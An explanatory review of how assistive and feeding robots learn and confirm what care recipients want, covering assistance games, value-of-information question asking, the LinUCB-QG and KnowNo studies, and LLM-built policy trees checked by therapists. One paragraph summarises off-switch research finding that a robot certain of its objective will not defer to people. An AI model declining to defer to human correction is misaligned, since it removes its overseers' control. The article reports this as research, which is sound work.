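# How Assistive Robots Can Find Out and Check What a Person Wants

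## Who the robots help, and why their wishes are hard to learn

Assistive robots help people who are ill, disabled or old with daily tasks. They bring food to the mouth, pull on sleeves, fetch glasses, guide people through buildings or coach them through exercises. To do any of this well, a robot has to estimate what its care recipient, the person it helps, wants from it. That can be hard, for example when a robot arm holds a spoonful of food in front of a woman with dementia who says nothing and whose mouth stays shut.

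Care staff see the same thing when a person holds the spoon, and they have many explanations for it. In *Understanding mealtime behavioral problems in nursing home residents living with dementia*, van Buuren, Perry and colleagues (2024) asked 67 people in the Netherlands, 60 of them health professionals, what came to mind when they thought of such problems, and condensed the 285 answers into 85 ideas. According to that list, the woman may not be hungry, or may not recognise the spoon. She may have apraxia, a difficulty in performing particular movements, or her mouth may hurt. The person feeding her may be going too fast. She may dislike the food, or she may no longer want to live. The panel included three relatives and nobody with dementia, so these are all other people's interpretations.

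Pasman and colleagues, cited in *A qualitative study of professional caregivers' perceptions*, reported that nurses reacted differently to a shut mouth or a turned head depending on how they interpreted it. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes how carers can misinterpret a patient in either direction. Untreated pain in the mouth or gut can make a patient refuse food, and if carers take this for a wish to die, she may die too early. Carers may also see a wish to live when a patient opens her mouth and swallows, although the carer's tap on her lips has only set off a reflex. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* points out that even the word "refusal" implies a deliberate act, whereas some researchers define the same behaviour as communication that the care itself provokes.

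### What the robots do, and who tests them

A physically assistive robot helps through physical interaction, such as feeding or dressing someone or fetching things. A socially assistive robot helps through social interaction, such as supporting therapy for autistic children, keeping an older person company or motivating someone to exercise. *Physically Assistive Robots*, a systematic review by Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), makes this distinction. The review screened 1,981 papers and kept 87, each with a user study of a robot that moves about or handles objects for disabled or older people. Most of the work concerns getting around, eating, and picking things up and putting them down. Dressing, bathing and taking medicine get little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them.

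Half of the 87 papers had no participant with a disability. Some researchers instead put blindfolds or braces on non-disabled volunteers, or asked them to fall on purpose. Disabled people were mostly missing from the later studies, which evaluate a finished system. Only 14 papers included a formative study (early research that shapes the design), and nearly all of those involved disabled people. In *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to recruitment, transport and the low number of disabled people at the universities where researchers find volunteers. As a result, much of the evidence on how well robots suit people comes from volunteers whose wishes are the easiest to learn, because they can speak, point and leave. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues also caution that researchers tend to assume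 users want the robot to do well on whatever the study measures, such as speed or accuracy, which earlier work has found is not always true.

### Four difficulties

Some people know exactly what they want but have trouble expressing it, so they need a better way to communicate with the robot. In home interviews for one of the projects that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues describe, most participants could control only one or two directions of movement, while the robot arm they would steer has seven. People who worked with the project teams for years also taught them that a person's voice is stronger on some days than others, which affects how accurately speech recognition works.

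A better communication channel does little for someone who has trouble understanding the question. The Dutch panel's list includes slower processing of information and reduced comprehension. A language barrier can add to the difficulty. *Navigating resistive behavior that adversely affects the intake of food and fluids* (van Buuren, van der Steen and colleagues, 2026), a study of five people with dementia who resisted food or drink, describes a woman who had lost nearly all of her Dutch, her second language, and whose carers did not understand her Spanish.

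Wishes also change and can conflict. One son in the same study said that his father had wanted to stay in bed all the time, but three weeks later sat talking happily in the living room for the first time in almost two years. Another resident wanted to control her meals but no longer understood how to eat. The help itself can also change what a person prefers, as Newman (2024) points out in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, which discusses robots that share household chores with people.

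Finally, the person may never have tried the option. Someone who has only been fed by human hands can only guess how a robot's spoon would feel. Newman warns that what people say they want in an imagined situation may not match what they want once they are in it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person discovers only by trying them. Most methods for inferring preferences from choices assume that people already choose more or less what they prefer, so these methods can fail when people are still finding out what they like.

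### Preference, value, need and best interest

"What the person wants" covers several things, which can differ even at a single meal. A preference is what a person would choose from given options. A 94-year-old in the 2026 Dutch study preferred the food of her own culture to the nursing home's, and could finish a whole bag of prawn crackers. A value is something a person cares about and would give as a reason for their preferences. The resident who wanted to be in control valued running her own meal. A need is something a person requires whether or not they would ask for it. One woman who had stopped eating and drinking started again after she received medicine to protect her stomach. Best interest is a judgement, often made by other people, about what would be best for the person all things considered. A psychologist in the study judged that if food and drink do not improve someone's quality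 of life, going without them is better than adding stress.

Prawn crackers satisfy a preference but may do little to meet a need. A robot that counts the spoonfuls a person accepts gathers, at most, evidence about their preferences, and it doesn't record the reasons for them.

### What a robot can adjust

*A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots*, by Canal, Alenyà and Torras, classifies the preferences a care recipient might have. Decision-making preferences help the robot choose its next action, such as announcing a movement or asking the person to shift in the chair. Configuration preferences set how it carries out that action, such as how fast, how forcefully and at what distance. Global preferences apply to most tasks, but a preference specific to one task overrides them when they conflict. The researchers tried out the taxonomy on an invented person, "Aunt Mery", an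 80-year-old with back pain and a healing fracture in her right arm.

| What the robot can adjust | What Aunt Mery wants at meals |
|---|---|
| Speed | Medium as a rule, slow at breakfast |
| Side of approach | Left in the kitchen, right in the dining room |
| Where the spoon stops | Outside the mouth |
| Talking | More when she eats alone |
| Asking her questions | Only when needed |

The table omits safety because Canal and colleagues hold that users should not be able to change the safety level. Their decision to record inability as a preference is more doubtful. Under this scheme, a person who cannot move the right arm "prefers" not to use it. This is convenient for a planning program, but it hides the difference between being unable and being unwilling, which matters once a robot learns from behaviour. Aunt Mery is fictional, so her inventors could fill in her answers themselves, and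 they left open how a robot would get such answers from a real person.

### Learning from choices

Value learning is an attempt to do that. It means working out a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes that stands for what the person wants, from what people say and do, instead of having a programmer write it in advance. The usual starting point is a model of how people choose, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring many kinds of evidence under one formula:

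P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The left side is the probability that the person picks option c, given their reward function r and the set C of options they could really have taken. On the right, r(c) is the score of the outcome that c leads to, and exp is the exponential function. The sum Σ runs over every option c′ in C, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta), which is zero or more, controls how closely choices follow scores. At zero the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option with the highest score.

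Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from the choice to the reward function:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability the robot gave to r before it saw the choice, and P(r | c) is the probability it gives to r afterwards. Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidate reward functions, so the probabilities again add up to one. Researchers call these probabilities the robot's "belief".

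Suppose the robot starts with two candidates that it considers equally likely. Under one, a slow approach of the spoon scores 1 and a fast approach scores 0. Under the other, the scores are swapped. With β at 1, a person who likes a slow approach will choose it with probability 0.73. One slow choice raises the robot's belief in that candidate from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. With β at 3, one slow choice raises it to 0.95. With β at 0, it stays at 0.50 however often the person chooses.

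The formula also covers behaviour that does not look like choosing. If someone switches the robot off in mid-movement, Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice of the interrupted movement over the complete one. They treat a push on the robot's arm as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Nobody listed these options, so the designer has to guess what they were, and a bad guess can make the inference wrong. For example, the robot should not treat a shut mouth as a choice if the person could not have opened it.

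### Why a robot would ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the problem into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the robot acts as well as watches. At each step the person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), where s is the state of the world, aH the person's action, aR the robot's action, and θ (theta) a set of numbers that specifies what the person wants. Only the person observes θ. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to the possible values of θ and updates them as it sees what the person does. Because they share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although nobody programmed teaching or learning as a goal. The robot can learn what the person wants, such as coffee in the morning, without wanting it for itself.

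A query, a question that the robot puts to the person, is useful only if the robot is uncertain about θ. If the robot were certain that θ was "slow", no answer could change what it did next, and asking would only delay the meal. If it thought slow and fast equally likely, an answer could change its action. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) has the robot ask only while the expected value of another question exceeds the burden of asking it, which a feeding robot can calculate at each bite. Similarly, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure of the objective has an incentive to leave its off switch working, provided that the person is not too irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people choose imperfectly, a robot without uncertainty will not defer to them.

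The proviso about irrationality matters a great deal in care. If a designer models a person with dementia as choosing almost at random, with β close to zero, the person's answers barely change the robot's belief, so the robot calculates that asking has little value. The model's other assumptions also fit poorly. It treats θ as fixed, but the man who stayed in bed one month was chatting in the living room the next. It also assumes that the person observes θ, which nobody does for an option they have never tried.

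Such games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on them used only small grid worlds with about ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has roughly 10^400 possible settings of θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general, even when the players' interests coincide. For a robot at the table, a more immediate limit is the effort its questions demand of the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tries to reduce that effort by targeting comparison questions at features that earlier teaching left unclear and by telling the person what to attend to. In simulation, targeting the questions was enough to beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few, and in a user study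 both measures improved what the robot learned.

Researchers often measure this effort, called workload, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, sometimes weighted by how much each mattered to the person, and a higher score means a heavier workload.

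A belief about a preference also needs confirmation, which means testing it against further evidence before anyone relies on it. The evidence can come from questions, feedback or other people. Feedback includes corrections, complaints, pushing the spoon away, and what happens after a change. The woman who ate again after stomach medicine gave her carers this last kind of feedback. A year later she was refusing food again and had more trouble focusing on the meal, and her carers could not be sure that the old explanation still held. The other people may be carers, relatives or surrogates (people who speak or decide for the care recipient). The woman with the shut mouth may not understand a question, and the meaning of her feedback is in dispute, but her family may remember what she liked before she fell ill.

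## A feeding robot that decides when to ask

Suppose a feeding robot is 70% sure that a woman wants another bite. Offering a bite she wants or holding back one she doesn't is worth 1, and a mistake is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it offers the bite, which is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks first, she may mishear the question or the speech recognition may fail, so say the answer it hears is right 90% of the time. After a yes, the robot is 95% sure that she wants the bite, so it offers it. After a no, it is only 21% sure, so it holds back. Because the robot follows the answer in both cases, it is right 90% of the time, and asking first is worth 0.9 minus the burden of the question on her. Asking is therefore better than acting at once if that burden is less than 0.2.

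Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to artificial agents that have to choose between asking their user and going ahead:

V(q) = Σ P(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

q is the question, y is a possible answer, and a is a possible action. EU(a) is the expected utility of an action, its average worth given what the agent believes now, and EU(a | y) is the same average after answer y. Each "max" takes the expected utility of the best action, and the sum covers all possible answers, each weighted by its probability P(y). The agent asks only if V(q) is larger than the utility lost by asking.

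The result depends on how reliable the answers are and how bad a mistake would be. If the woman's answers were right only 70% of the time, a no would leave the robot undecided at 50%, and the question would be worth nothing. If an unwanted spoonful is worth −1 instead of 0, because it might make her choke, the value of acting at once drops to 0.4, while asking first is still worth 0.87. The robot should then ask even if the question itself takes 0.4 off that value for her. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask clarifying questions on the same principle, when even their best action risks a large loss.

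### How the robot chooses between trying and asking

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a feeding robot that weighs the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it before picking up a piece of food. Any approach works for cantaloupe, but a carrot needs force and the right angle, and a banana is so soft that the fork has to go in tilted. A typical grocery store sells over 40,000 items, so the robot will often encounter food it has never handled.

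The researchers treat the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly sees a situation (the context), picks one of several actions, and finds out only how well that action worked. Here the context is a photograph of the food, which a neural network reduces to 2,048 numbers. Six of the actions are ways of spearing the food, combining three tilts of the fork with two rotations. The seventh is a query, in which the person tells the robot which of the six to use. The robot receives a reward of 1 for picking up the food and a penalty for the workload a query causes. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much success counts relative to workload.

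The robot's starting point is LinUCB, an existing algorithm that never asks. LinUCB estimates each action's chance of success from earlier attempts and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the robot has little experience of that action with similar food. It then picks the action with the highest total. The new method, LinUCB-QG, first compares the two actions with the best estimates:

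G = (optimistic estimate for the second-best action) − (pessimistic estimate for the best action)

The robot asks the person when G > w · (predicted workload), and otherwise acts as LinUCB would. The gap G is the most the robot could plausibly lose by choosing its top-ranked action instead of the second-ranked one, and w is a scaling factor the designers tune.

For example, the robot may estimate that a tilted fork succeeds 60% of the time and a vertical one 50%, each plus or minus 20 percentage points. The optimistic figure for the vertical fork is 0.7 and the pessimistic figure for the tilted one is 0.4, so G is 0.3. If w is 0.4 and the predicted workload is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the robot asks. For a person whose predicted workload is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.36, and the robot tries the tilted fork without asking. With more experience, the margins might shrink to 5 points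 each. G would then be zero, and the robot would ask neither person.

G is only a rough substitute for the value of a question. If the robot estimates that two actions each succeed 50% of the time, give or take 30 percentage points, G is 0.6. The robot is then likely to ask, although the answer would not help it if the two actions are in fact equally good.

### What answering costs

To predict workload, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Every minute or two, participants answered a question presented as coming from a robot, for about an hour and a half in total. In some conditions, they added numbers or transcribed a video at the same time. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required drawing a box around a piece of food or explaining why the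 robot had failed. After each question, participants rated their workload on a modified NASA-TLX. The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts a person's workload, without body sensors, from their starting workload and the questions they have been asked so far.

On a scale from 0 to 1, mean workload was 0.40 for the disabled participants and therapists and 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, which was nearly 0.3. The wording of the survey may explain some of the difference, because the researchers asked disabled participants how "mentally or physically" demanding the task was but asked non-disabled participants only about mental demand. The workload score also leaves out the frustration ratings that the survey collected. Everyone in the study could get through 90 minutes of questions on a computer,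 so the study provides little evidence about people who find answering very hard.

### The study with a real robot

In the second study, 19 people sat with a robot arm and plates of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Eighteen had no mobility limitation and were between 19 and 31 years old. The other was 46 and had multiple sclerosis. Each person tried three versions of the robot: one that never asked questions, one that always asked and one that used LinUCB-QG. They answered the robot's questions aloud. The robot had up to three attempts at each piece of food.

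| Per plate of three foods | Never asks | LinUCB-QG | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods picked up | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

The workload change in the table covers the whole session with each version. The paper's headline results, taken from this table, are that LinUCB-QG had 26% higher success than the robot that acted alone, or about half a piece of food more per plate, and a 47% smaller rise in workload than the robot that always asked. In most trials, LinUCB-QG asked about the banana and handled the other foods by itself. The robot that always asked still picked up the most food, and users rated it highest for success.

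The participant with multiple sclerosis, the only disabled person in the study, rated workload low for all three versions. The researchers suggest this is because the questions were simple and this person often asks for help in daily life. There was therefore little reason for the robot to ask this participant fewer questions. The robot could not adjust to this, because it assumed a starting workload of 0.5 for everybody and predicted later workload from a model fitted to a group.

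### Fewer questions for people who find answering harder

The effect of a high predicted workload is clearer in the simulations, where Banerjee and colleagues ran LinUCB-QG with different workload models. The table compares the model based on data from non-disabled people with the one based on data from disabled people and therapists. The combined score is 0.7 times success minus 0.3 times the rise in workload.

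| | Model from non-disabled people | Model from disabled people and therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Foods the robot asked about | 87% | 33% |
| Success per attempt | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Attempts per food | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Combined score, LinUCB-QG | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Combined score, always asking | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Combined score, never asking | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With the second model, the robot asked far less often and its success rate per attempt halved. It still got every food onto the fork eventually, but the person would have waited through nearly twice as many attempts. The selective robot's combined score was no better than that of a robot that always asked. With this model, LinUCB-QG did not have the best average score at any of the eight weightings the researchers tried. Never asking scored best when workload counted for more, and always asking scored best when success did.

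The drop from 87% to 33% mixes a change in predicted workload with a change in the rule, because the researchers tuned the scaling factor w separately for each workload model. It therefore doesn't show that disabled people want a third of the questions. The models' predictions also differ much more than the people's measured averages, which were only 0.04 apart. If the robot always asks, predicted workload rises from 0.5 to 1.0 under the second model but falls from 0.5 to 0.23 under the first. The researchers acknowledge that their model's predictions over time are "not always intuitive". The figures are also averages of just three simulated runs on two test foods, banana and carrot.

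The simulation shows that the method, with its designers' settings, can produce a robot that asks one group fewer questions and feeds them less successfully. The results also depend heavily on the weight given to success. When it was raised from 0.7 to 0.8, the robot asked about 80% of foods under the same model, and success per attempt rose to 0.56. The paper describes this weight as a user preference, but the researchers set it in these experiments. A robot using the method at home would first have to find out how much the person minds questions and dropped food.

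Data from disabled people are still useful. In another test, the researchers scored two robots using the workload model based on data from disabled people and therapists, with success weighted at 0.4. A robot that relied on non-disabled people's data scored 0.27, and one that used data from both groups scored 0.37. However, a robot that never asked would have scored 0.42 on the same measure.

The problem extends beyond this simulation, because any robot that assigns a penalty to questions will, other things being equal, ask less when the penalty is higher. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) calculates thresholds for a robot that has to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. His main table sets a penalty of 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking an unneeded question. When the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot acts without asking once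 it is more than 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the penalty for an unneeded question is 2, as in one of his alternative tables, the threshold falls to 71%. A person who finds answering twice as hard would therefore get a robot that acts on less certainty. The effect is weaker when mistakes carry a large penalty. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20, and when the doubt is about safety, the higher question penalty lowers the threshold only from 95% to 89%.

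How well the robot serves people who struggle to answer therefore depends largely on how heavily designers penalize mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues model the workload that questions add, but not the strain of watching the robot fail. Participants in the robot study rated how burdened they felt "because of the robot querying you", so the rating did not cover annoyance at losing a piece of banana. The researchers also argue that asking gives users a sense of agency, but their reward function has no term for it. A person who finds speech tiring may still prefer to be asked.

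A robot can also make each question easier to answer. Multiple choice may suit someone who cannot draw a box on a screen. The method can also greatly affect how many questions a person has to answer. Comparing every pair of robot settings in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) would have taken 153 comparisons. Performance measures can miss differences in how much effort the answers take. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step, so an easy question lowers the score as much as a hard one. A robot that asks once at every step and is right 90% of the time scores 0.45, while a robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70.

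### Asking when several plans look plausible

Other robots decide when to ask without estimating how much a question burdens the person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known system, KnowNo, which is designed for robots that plan with a large language model. Such models can be confident and wrong, so the researchers calibrate them by checking their confidence against cases with known answers.

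The language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list, and the model gives each option a probability. Beforehand, the researchers collect scenarios where they know the right option and record the probability the model gives it. For a target of 85%, they set the cut-off so that about 85% of those probabilities are above it. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks the person to choose. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives "another bite" 0.70, "a drink" 0.25 and "stop" 0.05, the robot would ask the person to choose between the bite and the drink.

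This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the right option is in the set at least as often as the target requires, even if the model's probabilities are poor. Robots using KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than robots using simpler methods. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts, but the language model knew only some of those preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps, compared with 38% of the tasks completed without any help.

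The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used for calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is less plausible when a task unfolds step by step. Ren and colleagues partly address this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps. But if the person's wishes change, last month's calibration could be misleading. The cut-off also doesn't account for consequences, so the robot would ask about two options even if the person liked them equally.

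*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the approach to cases where the robot may understand the request but be unable to carry it out. Someone who asks for a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" could be left-handed or right-handed. If both holes are plausible, the robot asks. If none of the movements it can generate would do what the person wants, it asks a human to correct it by steering the arm. In a task with a cup, humans intervened in 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% when a human supervisor decided when to step in.

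In that figure, a spoken question counts as a single step because the researchers consider answering easier than steering the arm. That is surely true for most people, but someone with slow or unclear speech could need a long time to answer and might be unable to use the hand controller to make a physical correction.

### When the answer is wrong

In the opening example, the woman's answers were right 90% of the time, but Banerjee and colleagues assume that the person always names the best way to pick up the food. Once the robot has an answer, it repeats that action until it succeeds or runs out of attempts, so a wrong answer can lead to several failed attempts. Ren and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the person helps faithfully, and they list human error as future work.

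Trusting answers too much can be worse than never asking. If the woman's answers were right only 60% of the time and the robot obeyed them, it would be right 60% of the time, compared with 70% if it offered the bite without asking, even if the question were no burden to her. A robot using the correct figure would offer the bite whatever she answered, so it would have no reason to ask. If someone says yes to every question, a yes carries no information, but a robot that assumes 90% accuracy would still calculate a 95% chance that she wants the bite.

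Some newer work no longer assumes that people answer perfectly. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a mobile robot has a remote human supervisor and must reason about that person's expertise, among other unknowns. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) deals with users who correct a robot and may be mistaken. Its system checks a correction against the world before learning from it, whereas earlier research on correcting robots usually assumed the guidance was useful. This check works for facts the robot can observe, such as whether a cup is on the table, but not for whether someone is still hungry.

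### Questions about means and questions about ends

Most of what LinUCB-QG asks about can be checked in that way, because it asks about means (how to achieve something, such as which fork angle will hold a slice of banana) rather than ends (what to achieve, such as whether the person wants banana at all). In the experiments, the robot assumed that the person wanted every piece on the plate. The 26% gain is in picking up food and doesn't show whether people ate what they wanted.

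The care recipient usually knows best what they want, and nobody else can easily verify it, but they aren't always the best person to ask how the robot should do it. Someone who has eaten bananas all their life may have no idea which of six fork positions suits a robot, and an engineer or the robot's own experience could settle the question. Misread wishes can also be harder to notice than bad advice about the fork, because the meal may continue with no visible sign of failure, whereas a poorly placed fork drops the banana.

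Several recent systems ask questions closer to what the person ultimately wants. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot that helps prepare food can ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled, which separates goals such as oatmeal and a parfait. It asks when its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the burden of interrupting. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) gives "feed me spaghetti before meatballs" as an example of a personal preference. Its method learns preferences only among plans that already meet the robot's constraints, so personalising a meal doesn't make it less safe. The questions in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), like those of Merker and colleagues, are about features that earlier teaching left unclear. A feeding robot might, for example, ask how much the person cares about the distance between its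 arm and their face.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the calculation from the start of this section within the assistance game framework. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for asking, which the user can set. The researchers criticise methods that ask whatever reduces uncertainty most, because the answer may be irrelevant to the task. In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. However, a language model played the users, so the results don't show how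 tiring real people would find the questions.

REVOIR also accounts for people's ability to correct an assistant after it has acted. When corrections were easy, asking first often had no advantage over acting and waiting for a correction. Acting first is reasonable for a written answer, which the user can reject in a few words. It is much riskier when feeding someone, because the food may already be in their mouth before they can object, and a person who cannot speak or push the spoon away may be unable to correct the robot at all.

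## Spoken reactions turned into robot rules and checked by therapists

A person who cannot push a robot's spoon away may still be able to tell the robot beforehand how to behave. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), Shankar, Ding and Gao tried three ways of getting such instructions from ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a wheeled, one-armed robot fetching things in a kitchen and setting them down near its user. They could influence how fast the robot moved, how far away it stopped, and how often it announced what it was doing. Every participant used all three methods, in varying order.

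| Method | What participants did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Picked levels for the settings in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose the better of two versions, over and over | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Free speech | Said or typed what they thought of each phase | 6 min 16 s on average |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants rated free speech as less work than comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. Free speech was also less demanding mentally and physically than the questionnaire, but its average effort and frustration scores were slightly higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to one participant who was already exhausted from the comparisons, and without that person both averages fall below the questionnaire's. They report no significance test for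 these differences, and in a group of ten one tired person can reverse the order. The study therefore gives good evidence that talking is easier than making dozens of comparisons, but weak evidence that it is easier than filling in the questionnaire, which was also two minutes quicker. The researchers object to questionnaires mainly because somebody has to write a new one whenever the robot gains an ability.

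### Why comparisons need so many answers

Comparing every pair among n options takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 153 for 18 options. Shankar and colleagues chose this method because it doesn't assume that preferences form a consistent order. Their example is a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. This shows that a robot cannot learn preferences about speed and talking separately, but it doesn't show that the person's preferences are inconsistent, since they could still rank the four combinations from best to worst.

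If a person's preferences followed a consistent order, far fewer questions would be enough. A knockout tournament finds the favourite among 18 options in 17 comparisons. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that each answer gives at most one bit of information. Since 18 options can be ordered in about 2^52.5 ways, a full ranking takes at least 53 comparisons.

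Active preference learning reduces the number further. The robot starts from a belief about the person's reward function r and picks the question with the largest information gain:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew r, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a woman liking a slow or a fast approach, and expects her to pick the one she likes 90% of the time. Asking her to choose between them then gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both options were the same slow approach, the robot would gain nothing, because her answer would be a coin toss whatever she wanted.

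The second term also keeps the robot from asking questions that are hard to answer. An earlier method called volume removal can make people choose between two options they find equally good or equally bad, according to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). However, active selection has to ask questions one at a time because each depends on all the answers before it, as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes, so the person has to stay available while the robot works out the next one.

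Merker and colleagues needed only ten questions per task for a robot arm carrying a mug, where four things mattered, such as the mug's distance from a laptop. Averaged over their simulated settings, their targeted questions beat ordinary active selection by 13% after five answers and 11% after ten. In their user study, participants reported less workload when the robot told them what it was unsure about. They also reported much less physical demand than an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload between the two groups could be due to chance. The 12 participants, whose average age was 24, had been told what the robot should achieve, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

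Shankar and colleagues consider even active selection too demanding for people with severe paralysis, but they didn't try it. Their 30-minute result applies to the most laborious form of comparison.

### From a remark to a rule

Speaking freely takes less effort for the person, but a language model has to infer the details they don't state. In the paralysis study, the model receives the transcript, the person's answers to an interview about their diagnosis and equipment, a description of each phase of the task, and the possible levels of each setting. FEAST, a feeding system described in the next section, also turns speech into robot behaviour.

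Suppose a man who has had a stroke watches the robot drive up to him and says, "that scared me, it's too fast". The remark is the researchers' example, but the man and the outputs below are invented to show the steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, takes the role of an occupational therapist and writes a profile. It sorts the facts into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, the profession's standard scheme for describing a person's abilities, habits and surroundings. The fright might go under "values and beliefs". The prompt forbids the model to infer a diagnosis that nobody has supplied.
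2. The same model writes a belief with a default, any exceptions, and a reason: medium speed, but low speed when approaching him, because a fast approach frightens him.
3. It converts the belief into a decision tree. "Is the robot approaching the user?" leads to low speed if yes and medium speed if no. Each of the three settings gets its own tree.
4. The system repeats these steps ten times, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, scores the form of all the trees. Each question must test one observable condition, have separate branches for yes and no, and lead to a permitted setting on every path. The system keeps the set with the highest score, or calls for a human reviewer if none is perfect.

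In the first two steps, the system has to interpret the man's words. He has said nothing about distance or announcements, but the system must produce trees for both. He may have been frightened because the robot approached without speaking, in which case an announcement might help him more than a slower approach. "Too fast" could also refer to that one movement or to everything the robot does.

The model also has to supply a reason. In an example belief from the paper, the robot keeps a larger distance because the user "expressed discomfort with robot entering personal space due to stroke". The stroke may be the cause, for instance if the person cannot fend the robot off with a weak arm, but many people who have never had a stroke also dislike having a machine that close. Both explanations lead to the same setting today but could lead to different ones later, because a fright may wear off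 after a week with the robot while weakness may not. The finished tree contains only questions and settings, so someone who sees only the tree cannot tell which explanation produced it.

The last step would not catch a misreading, because the judging model is told to ignore clinical logic. A well-formed tree that made the robot speed up towards a frightened man would get a perfect score. When several sets get perfect scores, the system uses the one it generated first. If some of the ten runs identified the man's problem as the robot's speed and others as its silence, the order of the runs could decide how the robot behaves, and nobody would learn that the results had differed. The researchers rejected a majority vote because trees of different shapes are hard to compare. They could instead have compared the settings that the ten sets produce at each moment of the task. Differences between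 the settings would be an easy way to tell that the robot should ask him another question.

### What each check was a check against

Shankar and colleagues tested the parts of this system and its results separately.

| Check | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning | The practice framework and the person's words | All three within one point of each other on 93.3% of items |
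| Two experts traced beliefs into the trees | The model's own beliefs | 42 of 42 carried over |
| GPT-5.1 scored 360 deliberately damaged policies | The faults the researchers had inserted | 96.9% accuracy |
| The same therapists rated the finished policies | Practical risks and the person's stated preferences | All three within one point on 90.0% of items |
| Participants rated their own policies | Their own opinion | Within one point of each other 86.7% of the time, on average |

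The percentages for therapists and participants measure agreement between raters, not accuracy. Three therapists who all gave a policy 2 out of 5 would agree perfectly that it was poor. Raters who only use 4 and 5 are always within one point of each other, whatever they are rating. The researchers describe the ratings as favourable, but the agreement figures add little to that. The participants' figure adds even less because each participant rated a different policy.

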